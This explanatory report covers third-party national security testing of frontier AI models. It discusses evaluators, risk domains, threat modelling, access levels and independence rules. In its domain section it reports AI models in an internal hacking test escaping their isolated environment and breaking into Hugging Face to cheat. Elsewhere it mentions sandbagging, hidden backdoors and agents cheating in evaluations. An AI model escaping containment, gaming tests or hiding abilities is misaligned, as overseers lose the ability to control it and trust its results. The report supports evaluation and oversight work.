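# Third-party evaluation of AI models for national security risks

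## What is a national security evaluation of an AI model, and who performs it?

A national security evaluation of an AI model tests whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or whether it might act against the people operating it. The company that made the model usually tests it first. Because the company has an interest in finding its own product safe, government institutes and outside research groups then run their own tests, often before the public can use the model.

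On 26 October 2026, for example, OpenAI gave an unreleased model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. SecureBio tested, among other things, whether the model would help a user get past DNA synthesis screening, the checks that sellers of made-to-order DNA run to catch orders for dangerous sequences. Separate filters block such requests in the finished product, but the model should also have refused them with the filters off, as earlier OpenAI models had done every time. It refused 2.1% of them. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, and the corrected model refused every request with the filters off. OpenAI released it on 17 November, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

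### The basic terms

GPT-6.2 Astra is a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when it was developed. SecureBio ran a pre-deployment evaluation, which takes place before public release. The evaluation used two kinds of test that are easy to confuse.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at full effort with no safeguards restricting it. OpenAI supplied a variant without any biological safeguards for this, and it scored 69.8% on the screening-evasion task, slightly below the 72.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. A safeguard evaluation measures how well refusals, filters and monitoring stop a model from helping with harm. The 2.1% refusal rate is one such measurement. Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer has trained into the model, and system-level safeguards are filters and classifiers placed around it.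 SecureBio found the fault in the model-level safeguards. Versions with the full production safeguards always blocked the task, so an ordinary user of the finished product would not have received help. Model-level refusals matter when someone tricks the filters or when the developer switches the filters off for a trusted customer.

A score means little unless the reader knows which configuration of the model produced it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, switched off the cyber safeguards for the tests in its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and warned that the results do not describe the models as released to the public. Similarly, a perfect refusal rate is not evidence that a model lacks the ability to do what it refuses to do.

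Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with prompts, tools, supporting software and a computing budget, and it can greatly change the result of an evaluation. When UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated attacks against computer networks in April 2026, it allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that performance was still rising at that limit. A capability score is therefore better read as a lower bound on a model's ability than as an upper bound.

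Uplift is the gain in a person's ability to do a task with the model over what that person could do with other tools. Measuring it requires human participants and a comparison group, which a quiz of the model lacks. In a study described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet. This result shows uplift in writing a plan, which falls short of showing uplift in carrying one out. SecureBio directors Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *SecureBio AI*, their review of the organisation's previous year, that how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk "remains an open question".

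Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its maker cannot enforce safeguards, and the capability result is most of what matters. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that evaluators also need the freedom to retrain the model, because a misuser would have it. They add that a closed model's weights might leak, which is a reason to test some closed models as if they were open. UK AISI found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, a dangerous ability in a well-guarded model today will probably be available in a downloadable model within a year, which is another reason to measure the capabilities of closed models.

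### What makes an evaluator a third party

Third-party evaluation is testing by a body that neither built the model nor is under its developer's control. The term describes only the evaluator's relation to the developer. A government institute is a third party to OpenAI, but it belongs to a government with its own political leadership and interests in the national AI industry. In November 2026, officials at the US testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

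A private research organisation may be independent of both developer and government or work under contract to either, and it often combines several of these roles. Mueller and Donoughe report that during 2025 SecureBio won a contract from the US centre, took part in another for the EU's AI Office, and licensed its tests to several frontier developers. It also gave developers lists of dangerous biological topics to filter out of their training data. An organisation that does this is slightly less of an outsider, because it may later examine a model whose training it helped shape. For the GPT-6.2 Astra tests, SecureBio took OpenAI's suggestions on elicitation but kept control of its own methods.

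The Federation of American Scientists argues in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. "Entirely" seems too strong, because government institutes also test models, though they can test an unreleased model only if its developer shares it.

Each type of body has something the others lack. Thurnherr and colleagues compared them as developers of tests, a separate job from running the tests, but much of the reasoning carries over:

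- Government bodies can use classified information, keep sensitive methods secure and stay independent of the companies' money. This matters more as policy comes to rest on secret criteria: Executive Order 14409 defines the models it covers by a classified threshold of cyber capability. The price is cost, and governments tend to be slow to build skills in new fields.
- Contractors working with a government body add rare expertise and may still get access to classified material, at the cost of more coordination.
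- Independent groups on grants can try experimental methods and repeat one another's work. They answer less directly to the public, and a group that lives on developers' fees has a reason to keep its customers happy.
- Developers know their own models best and have the fullest access to them. They also have the plainest conflict of interest.

The government's advantage is narrower than it may look. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that much of the work on biological tests needs no security clearance, because evaluators can learn a good deal by checking whether a model gives useful guidance on ordinary laboratory problems. Clearance is essential when the test itself would contain secrets, and private firms cannot do the work at all when it involves the most sensitive material.

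### The main evaluators

In the United States, the lead body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which developed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It tests models under voluntary agreements, and neither developers nor other federal agencies are legally required to act on its findings, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026). By November, the centre had become an independent division of the Commerce Department, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), PBS News reported. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

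CAISI also chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, through which other agencies lend their specialists. The founding members included the Defense Department and its National Security Agency, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce covers nuclear, biological and chemical security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, and conventional military capabilities, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Members develop tests and assess risks together. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

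The national laboratories contribute knowledge that few others may lawfully hold, especially about nuclear weapons. Most of them are federally funded research and development centres. The government funds their work and sets its purpose, but a university, non-profit or company runs them under a long-term contract, so whether to call them "government" or "private" is partly a matter of preference.

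UK AISI is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with more than 100 technical staff. The institute reported that between November 2023 and late 2025 it studied more than 30 frontier systems in cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy and other fields, and found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. Transformer put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. It also noted that developers' published accounts of several 2026 models credit UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities and mention none from CAISI. This is only weak evidence that CAISI found fewer, because it may share its findings privately or in classified form. UK AISI's position is also insecure. Like CAISI, it lacks regulatory powers, and in September 2026 there were reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would not give it their new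 models (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*). Yet by 1 December the institute had published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off, a configuration unavailable to ordinary customers.

Outside government, the research organisations tend to specialise. SecureBio works on biology. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, is best known for measuring the longest tasks a model can finish unaided, based on the time a human expert would need. UK AISI borrowed this method for its cyber tests. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI lists it as the outside tester for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) in its published account of GPT-5.6. RAND, a large non-profit that operates several federally funded research centres for the US military, has studied whether language models help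 people plan biological attacks.

Companies sell evaluation as a service. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that Irregular, a security firm, developed 23 private hacking challenges with Anthropic, which used them to test its models' ability to find and exploit weaknesses. Scale AI, a firm that supplies training data and testing, became an approved evaluator for the US institute in early 2025. Under the agreement, the two would design tests jointly and Scale would run them. A developer of any size could then test a model once and choose whether to share the results with the institute. Scale AI argued that this would spare governments the cost of running their own testing operation. However, the subjects it named were mathematics, reasoning and coding. These are general abilities, and a good score in them is by itself weak evidence about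 a model's usefulness for weapons or attacks.

### From voluntary promises to testing agreements

Outside testing of frontier models began with voluntary commitments that seven US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made at the White House in July 2023. The companies agreed to have internal and external experts test their models before release. The British and American governments each announced an AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. Neither government gave its institute the power to compel developers to submit models for testing.

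The US institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements were to give it access to major new models before and after release. TRAINS followed on 20 November 2024, shortly before the United States hosted an international network of such institutes in San Francisco for its first meeting.

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. In February the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the American institute as CAISI. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer in 2026 that it was still testing frontier models as it had under the previous administration.

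On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements allow testing before and after release and in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. Developers frequently provide models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Besides safety, the stated aims include giving the government a clear view of where the United States stands in international AI competition. Industry initially reacted well, with the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, praising CAISI as the right place for voluntary work with companies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Later that month the Commerce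 Department removed a section of its website about the agreements without explanation, Transformer found.

CAISI said at the time of the announcement that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. It did not list the models or the results.

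## Which risk domains are covered, and how does a domain become a test?

All the bodies that oversee or test frontier models cover cyberattacks, and most also cover biological and chemical weapons. They differ on whether to cover nuclear weapons and models that might escape their operators' control, and on whether a model's country of origin is itself a risk.

CAISI and UK AISI run tests themselves. The classified US process under Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capability. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) instead lists the risks that developers who sign it must assess in their own models. They sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

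| Domain | CAISI | UK AISI | Classified US process | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chemical | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear | Not named in its mandate; the Energy Department has the expertise | Not among its main published domains | No | Yes |
| Loss of control | Not named in its mandate | Yes | No | Yes |
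| Foreign-made models | A domain of its own | Tested like other models | No | No separate category |

The CAISI column follows the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, under which the centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The U.S. Department of Commerce used the same phrase in its original description of CAISI, so the centre's new name has not changed its priorities. The name comes from President Trump's campaign to have AI called "Super Intelligence", which Hendrix (2026) discussed in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*

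The lists differ partly because they serve different purposes. An institute lists the risks it intends to test, while the EU code lists the risks a developer is accountable for, so the code can include nuclear weapons even if no EU official could grade a test on them. The classified process probably covers only cyber because models have advanced fastest there and a hacking test can run entirely on computers.

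Politics explains much of the rest. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI gave three examples of what dangerous models could do: help non-experts towards weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, and evade human control by deception. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, still quoted that definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and CAISI's later mandate includes no equivalent to evading human control. CAISI does have new duties concerning other countries: looking for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, and guarding against foreign regulation of American technology.

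Loss of control now seems less speculative. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that helped them cheat. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in August by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats the incident as a case of both dangerous capability and loss of control. CAISI's "such as" wording allows for work on loss of control, and the centre has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations.

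### From a domain to a test

A domain such as biological weapons is too broad to test directly, so evaluators first need a threat model that states who could cause which harm, by which steps, and where AI would help. NIST's draft guide calls this a threat profile and recommends that developers write one for each kind of misuse before they train a model.

A harmless invented case shows the procedure. A dairy makes a famous blue cheese and does not share its mould culture. Someone wants to make a copy at home and pass it off as the original at a regional show.

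The harm is a forged cheese that wins a prize. The actor needs a more precise description than "a forger", because a restaurant chef and a teenager would need very different help. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six attributes for describing an actor, each with four or five levels: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. The forger here is a home cook who can write prompts but not modify a model, knows nothing about ripening cheese, works alone with shop-bought equipment, and has less than $1,000 and about three months.

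Developers are often much less specific, as Zhang found in an April 2026 survey of twelve developers' published safety policies. Magic, a small AI company, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Amazon's actor for weapons risks was "a non-subject matter expert", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor. Two companies can therefore report on what looks like the same risk while assuming quite different actors. Using Zhang's levels would at least expose the disagreement, although some of the boundaries, such as the one at $1,000, look fairly arbitrary.

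The next stage is to lay out the steps the cook must complete: find a recipe, obtain milk and the mould culture, make the curd, ripen the wheel for ten weeks, fix whatever goes wrong, and get the result past the judges. NIST points out that a model usually helps with only some of the tasks in such a chain, and that controls on physical materials may matter more than anything the model can do.

The evaluator then looks for the step that stops this actor. CSIS compares a harmful outcome to a gate at some height and the actor's resources to a ladder. Money, training, materials and staff are rungs the actor already has, AI may add others, and the remaining gap is the distance to harm. The home cook can easily find recipes but gets stuck at ripening, when the rind turns the wrong colour and no book quite describes the problem. The cook also lacks the guarded culture, which a chatbot cannot supply.

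The blocking step is easy to misidentify. In a 2025 laboratory study, AI failed to help novices much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, though the novices' lack of hands-on skill was an obvious explanation. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a better model can correct its advice more easily than it can teach hands-on skill.

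The evaluator can now write a task that represents the blocking step. For the cheese, the model might be given photographs and temperature records from 100 failing wheels, and experts would mark its diagnosis and remedy. NIST's guide describes formats that range from written questions, through questions with software tools, to experiments in which a person follows the model's instructions in a real laboratory. It recommends starting with cheap tests and moving to more realistic, expensive ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest a risk. The 100-wheel task is a cheap test, which could be followed by an expensive one in which novices ripen real cheese. Scale AI's DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed through a partnership with the US centre, is meant to help government agencies judge the risk of models in that field, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through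 CAISSI partnership* (2026).

A score on the task still has to be compared with a baseline. NIST's guide deals with marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Suppose home cooks using books and web search correct 30 of the 100 faults, and similar cooks using the new model correct 55, a gain of 25 points. If cooks using last year's model corrected 47, the new model adds only eight points over that model.

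Comparing a new model with an older one and comparing it with no AI are both legitimate, but they answer different questions. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. The study therefore estimates how much the newer model adds over the older one, but not how much either adds over no AI.

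If evaluators compare each model only with the one before it, they can miss small gains that add up to a large one, because no single release looks alarming. An evaluator should therefore probably keep a comparison group without AI, even when hardly anyone works that way any more. The US centre is still developing its advice on such studies, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft until 22 February 2027.

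The last step is to set a threshold, preferably before anyone sees the results. Suppose the show's organisers would worry if aided cooks could correct 60 faults. They might set the threshold at 50, because a determined forger could spend longer on the problem than the testers did. NIST calls this allowance a margin of safety. The new model crosses this threshold even though it improves on its predecessor by only eight points.

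The threshold should also state how many attempts the model is allowed. Zhang asks whether a test should allow five tries or 100. The answer depends on the actor's time and money, because an actor with more resources can keep trying after more failures.

### What one score means for a novice, an expert and a state

Suppose that the model, working alone, diagnoses 65 of the 100 faults correctly. That is a large improvement for the home cook, whose forgery was blocked at this step. The cook still lacks the mould culture, the other main obstacle, so the prize may remain out of reach.

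A professional cheesemaker might diagnose 85 and would do worse by following the model. The model could still be useful to the professional, who might want help imitating the guarded culture, but a test built around ripening faults would miss that.

In this example, a national dairy company is the closest equivalent to a state. It already employs experts, owns ripening rooms and can pay for years of failed attempts, so a score of 65 is almost no guide to whether the model would help it. The company might care more about monitoring 10,000 wheels with a smaller staff, or about hiding the project from the original dairy. CSIS therefore wants evaluations to record changes in speed, scale, reliability and concealment as well as the expertise required, along with the physical obstacles that remain and any help the same ability gives defenders.

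The number of possible actors also matters. Novices have far fewer resources than states but are far more numerous, so modest help to novices could add more risk than the same help to states. NIST's guide recommends that developers consider how many malicious actors there may be, along with their motives and abilities.

A developer can thus rule out that a model would help one type of actor without ruling it out for another. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. This is a much weaker claim than saying the model would help an amateur build one.

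The ladder helps show what a score leaves out, but it has a serious gap as a measuring device because CSIS offers no unit for the remaining distance. It can also suggest that help with any rung is enough, when a forger without the culture will fail however good the advice on ripening becomes.

### Nuclear and radiological risk

Nuclear weapons are the domain that outsiders are least able to test, mainly because of the law. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category called Restricted Data, which covers information about designing nuclear weapons, making them, and producing the material for them. Such information is classified from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it, and the US government has maintained that this applies even when a private person works it out independently.

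An evaluator without a security clearance can therefore complete only part of the procedure. They may not know which technical step holds a weapons programme back, cannot lawfully obtain the secret answers needed to mark a test, and may be unable to tell a correct answer from a confident mistake. An evaluator with clearance can do all this but cannot publish the questions.

Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, involve fewer secrets than nuclear weapons. Much of the difficulty is getting the material, which a model cannot supply. Outside evaluators could probably do more in this area than they do. Zhang found that when developers' policies describe an actor under the combined heading of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the descriptions mostly refer to chemical and biological weapons.

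The fullest public account of a nuclear evaluation is of work by Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the nuclear stockpile and works against proliferation. The work began in April 2024. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year in a secure environment red-teaming Claude models, which means deliberately trying to draw out dangerous answers. Anthropic's account does not include what the models got right or wrong.

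The NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from an ordinary one about energy, medicine or policy, and kept its level of secrecy low enough to share with Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations. Because the NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' chats, Anthropic generated artificial prompts from NNSA examples. The agency checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic refined it and repeated the exercise. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of prompts at more than 300.

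The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly, so about three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were roughly 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless prompts on average could still flag none of those 80 by luck.

Real traffic is different because almost everyone who mentions nuclear weapons has an innocent reason. Suppose one such conversation in 1,000 is a real attempt at misuse and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would then flag about ten innocent conversations for every real attempt. Anthropic saw such mistakes when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A further step that reviewed several flagged conversations together showed that they were harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from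 Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that in August 2025 Anthropic was using the classifier on only a limited amount of traffic. It also reported that Anthropic had used the artificial prompts both to train and to test the classifier. If so, the published accuracy is likely somewhat too high. The figures measure how well the safeguard works, not what the model itself knows about nuclear weapons.

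Chatbots cannot provide enriched uranium, which is a strong reason to doubt that they could help terrorists or lone amateurs build nuclear weapons. It is a weaker reason in the case of governments, which may already have reactors, engineers and factories. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) argue that language models could make up for some of the tacit knowledge such states lack, meaning the practical know-how that experts normally pass on in person. Models might also help states run the fuel cycle and, combined with modern manufacturing, allow a programme to operate from smaller and less conspicuous sites.

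Allison and Herzog describe the result as a race between concealment and detection, and write the balance at time *t* as

RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*)

where RAI is their "Relative Advantage Index", *P* is the ability of a state to evade detection and *D* is the ability of others to detect it. They start *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, so the index begins at −30 and detection has the advantage. With AI, *P* follows an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. *D* moves in steps, because inspectors have tended to gain new powers and tools only after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. If the index rises above zero, a state that hides its programme is more likely to succeed than to get caught.

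The starting values are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog present the index as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. The index can show what would follow if AI improved concealment faster than detection, but whether AI is doing so is an empirical question.

Allison and Herzog also respond to the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into nuclear programmes, because weak institutions and missing know-how have held programmes back before. They argue that general-purpose AI is already everywhere, so most states will have people who can use it, much as Ukraine's hobby drone racers became the core of its military drone operations. The analogy seems strained, because a nuclear engineer mostly cannot fail, learn and try again the same afternoon, as a drone pilot can. A quiz for novices would not help settle the disagreement, but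 cleared evaluators could partly test it by giving competent engineers a realistic problem with and without a model and measuring the time saved.

There is a good case for leaving this testing to government. Government laboratories have the answers, intelligence agencies know the most about other states' programmes, and a detailed public test could reveal sensitive information. An outside group that wrote its own nuclear questions might produce a poor test or break the law.

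However, the public has to trust the result. CAISI's mandate is to lead *unclassified* evaluations and does not list nuclear weapons, and the NNSA's work with Anthropic depended on the company's willingness to cooperate. Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but they don't have to adopt it. The EU code also calls on developers to assess nuclear risk, though many of them have no access to the relevant secrets.

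A sensible division would have government test models on weapon design and outsiders test the surrounding skills that involve no secrets, such as general engineering, simulation and fault-finding. Biology evaluators take a similar approach when they use ordinary laboratory problems. Government could also publish which models it had examined, when, and whether it had found cause for concern. This would give outsiders considerably more information than they get now without revealing anything about how to build a weapon.

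### Disputes at the edges

People disagree about whether influence operations belong on the list. The EU code includes harmful manipulation by any model, whereas CAISI's mandate mentions influence only in connection with adversaries' systems. A model can clearly write propaganda in bulk, but CSIS points out that political influence also requires an audience and access to platforms. A test that counts persuasive messages would therefore exaggerate the danger from someone with no audience and might understate the danger from a state broadcaster. Governments in Britain and the United States have also been wary of security testing that turns into judging speech.

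Military decision support fits the procedure even less well, because the harm could come from an authorised officer who follows bad advice, with no malicious actor involved. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that AI will shorten the time for human judgement and that leaders under stress may trust a machine over themselves. US defence policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and CSIS wants independent evaluators to check whether that judgement remains meaningful once a model ranks threats and proposes options. Civilian testers have had little authority to do so. The 2023 order behind NIST's misuse guide excluded AI that forms part of a national security system, which left the armed forces largely responsible for testing the systems they use.

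## What access and independence does an outside evaluator need?

Almost all outside testing of unreleased models depends on the developer's consent, so the developer decides what an evaluator sees, for how long, and often what the evaluator may publish. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how much time the evaluator gets. More of one does not make up for too little of another, and even deep access is of little use to an evaluator who has only four days.

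### Levels of access

At the lowest level of access, the evaluator uses the same public interface as any customer. The developer reveals nothing extra, but testing can begin only after release. Filters hide much of what the model can do, so an evaluator who collects a hundred refusals could wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability. Limits on the number of requests may also leave too few answers for a reliable score. Opening the same interface to the evaluator before release lets the developer fix problems the evaluator finds, but it means showing an outsider an unannounced product.

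The next level of access is to a version of the model without safeguards, often called "helpful-only" because it hasn't been trained to refuse requests. With this version, and with the filters off, the evaluator can tell whether the model can't do a task or just won't. But a dishonest evaluator, or someone who had hacked an honest one, could use this version in a real cyberattack.

Visible reasoning is the chain of thought a model writes out before it answers. It helps evaluators avoid mistaking a failed test for a lack of ability, because they can see whether the model was stuck, misread the task, or knew the answer and held it back. Developers have a reason to keep this text private, since rivals could train their own models on it, but they have become more willing to share it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR see the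 raw reasoning of their most capable internal models.

Fine-tuning is further training on examples that the evaluator chooses. A model that refuses or fails a task when prompted may do it after a little fine-tuning, so fine-tuning gives a better idea of the most it can do. The main leak risk is the evaluator's own work, because anyone who obtained the training examples and the methods that defeated the safeguards could use them to misuse the model.

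Charnock and colleagues rate access to log-probabilities as about as deep as access to fine-tuning. Log-probabilities show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text, including text it did not produce. If a model gives a dangerous short answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 100 times has only about a 1% chance of seeing it, while an attacker who can ask 50,000 times will almost certainly get it. Log-probabilities can reveal the answer without so many attempts. They can also reveal a model's size and parts of its design, which developers regard as trade secrets.

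Access to model internals lets an evaluator inspect and alter the activity inside the network as it runs. A model that behaves well in a test may still have a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) or may be underperforming on purpose, and this access helps evaluators avoid wrongly concluding that it is safe. Access to internals also carries the most serious leak risk, because someone with enough data about them might reconstruct some of the model's parameters. Evaluators can reduce that risk by working on the developer's premises or through an interface that keeps the parameters on the developer's servers. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried such methods on a closed model. OpenAI has since agreed to let one firm, Goodfire, analyse the internals of its models.

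Access to staff and documents protects against a different mistake, taking the developer's word for something. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but accepted the conclusion based on other evidence.

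*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a subtler case. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement was defensible, but the private version would have left readers with a different impression.

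Some faults are outside the model. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities that prompting the finished model would not have exposed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development than the final version that outsiders usually test, so testing that version could not have caught it. The drawback of this access is that evaluators learn about training methods and unreleased products, and will still have that knowledge when they go on to work with a competitor.

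Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three levels. Access Level 1 includes visible reasoning, basic information about the model, and versions of it without safeguards. Level 2 adds fine-tuning and log-probabilities, and they think developers could offer it today without much extra risk. Level 3 adds the model's internals and full documentation, and would suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation's result. They match the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU code of practice, but accept that the code can be read in other ways.

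The access an evaluator needs depends on the question. An evaluator can probably test whether a model gives novices useful advice on laboratory work with a version without safeguards and a view of the model's reasoning, plus the ability to fine-tune it if the developer plans to release the weights. That access isn't enough to find out whether a model is hiding something, because the model's own output may be misleading. The evaluator probably also needs access to the model's internals and records of how it behaved in training and inside the company.

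### The terms of an engagement

AEF-1, a standard from an association of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. It covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio helped develop AEF-1 and has published an account of how it applies the standard.

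AEF-1 does not specify how much time evaluators should get, but under the EU code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got one week, and that no developer appeared to have allowed more than 20 days. SecureBio found within five working days that GPT-6.2 Astra failed to refuse screening-evasion requests, but that fault was obvious. Evaluators with a week or two can run the tests they already have, but they can rarely build new ones or repeat those that went wrong. If the window is long, however, the developer may keep changing the model until the results describe a version that nobody will use.

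SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, takes no money from others, and discloses which arrangement applies. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. Some evaluators go further and refuse payment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no money from Anthropic for its study of the company's research this autumn but accepted free tokens. An evaluator that refuses fees still has to pay its staff, so its independence then depends on its donors.

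SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the write-up. It asks for model versions without safeguards, and if it considers its access inadequate, it says so in its public report. This disclosure matters because even when the evaluator chooses the method, a developer can shape the result by withholding the version that would have scored highest.

Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can flag confidential business information for removal, but they may not remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds dangerous biological detail, and tells readers whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so the developer's summary is not the only account.

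The rule against hiding unfavourable findings can be hard to apply because the same information can be both unfavourable and confidential. The amount of computing a developer used in training, for instance, is both a trade secret and evidence about risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026) that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

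*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 makes captured evaluators look independent. It gives the hypothetical example of a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, and founds an evaluation group with money from their father, who also invests in the company. While he is evaluating the company's model, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. According to the paper, AEF-1 does not cover recent employment or pending job offers, has lax rules on family ties, and allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

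The Forum could fix most of this with longer disclosure forms and cooling-off periods. Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer. An evaluator who hopes to test the developer's next model has a reason to judge this one leniently, even if the developer pays them nothing. No conflict-of-interest policy can remove that incentive while access is at the developer's discretion.

### Evaluators inside the companies

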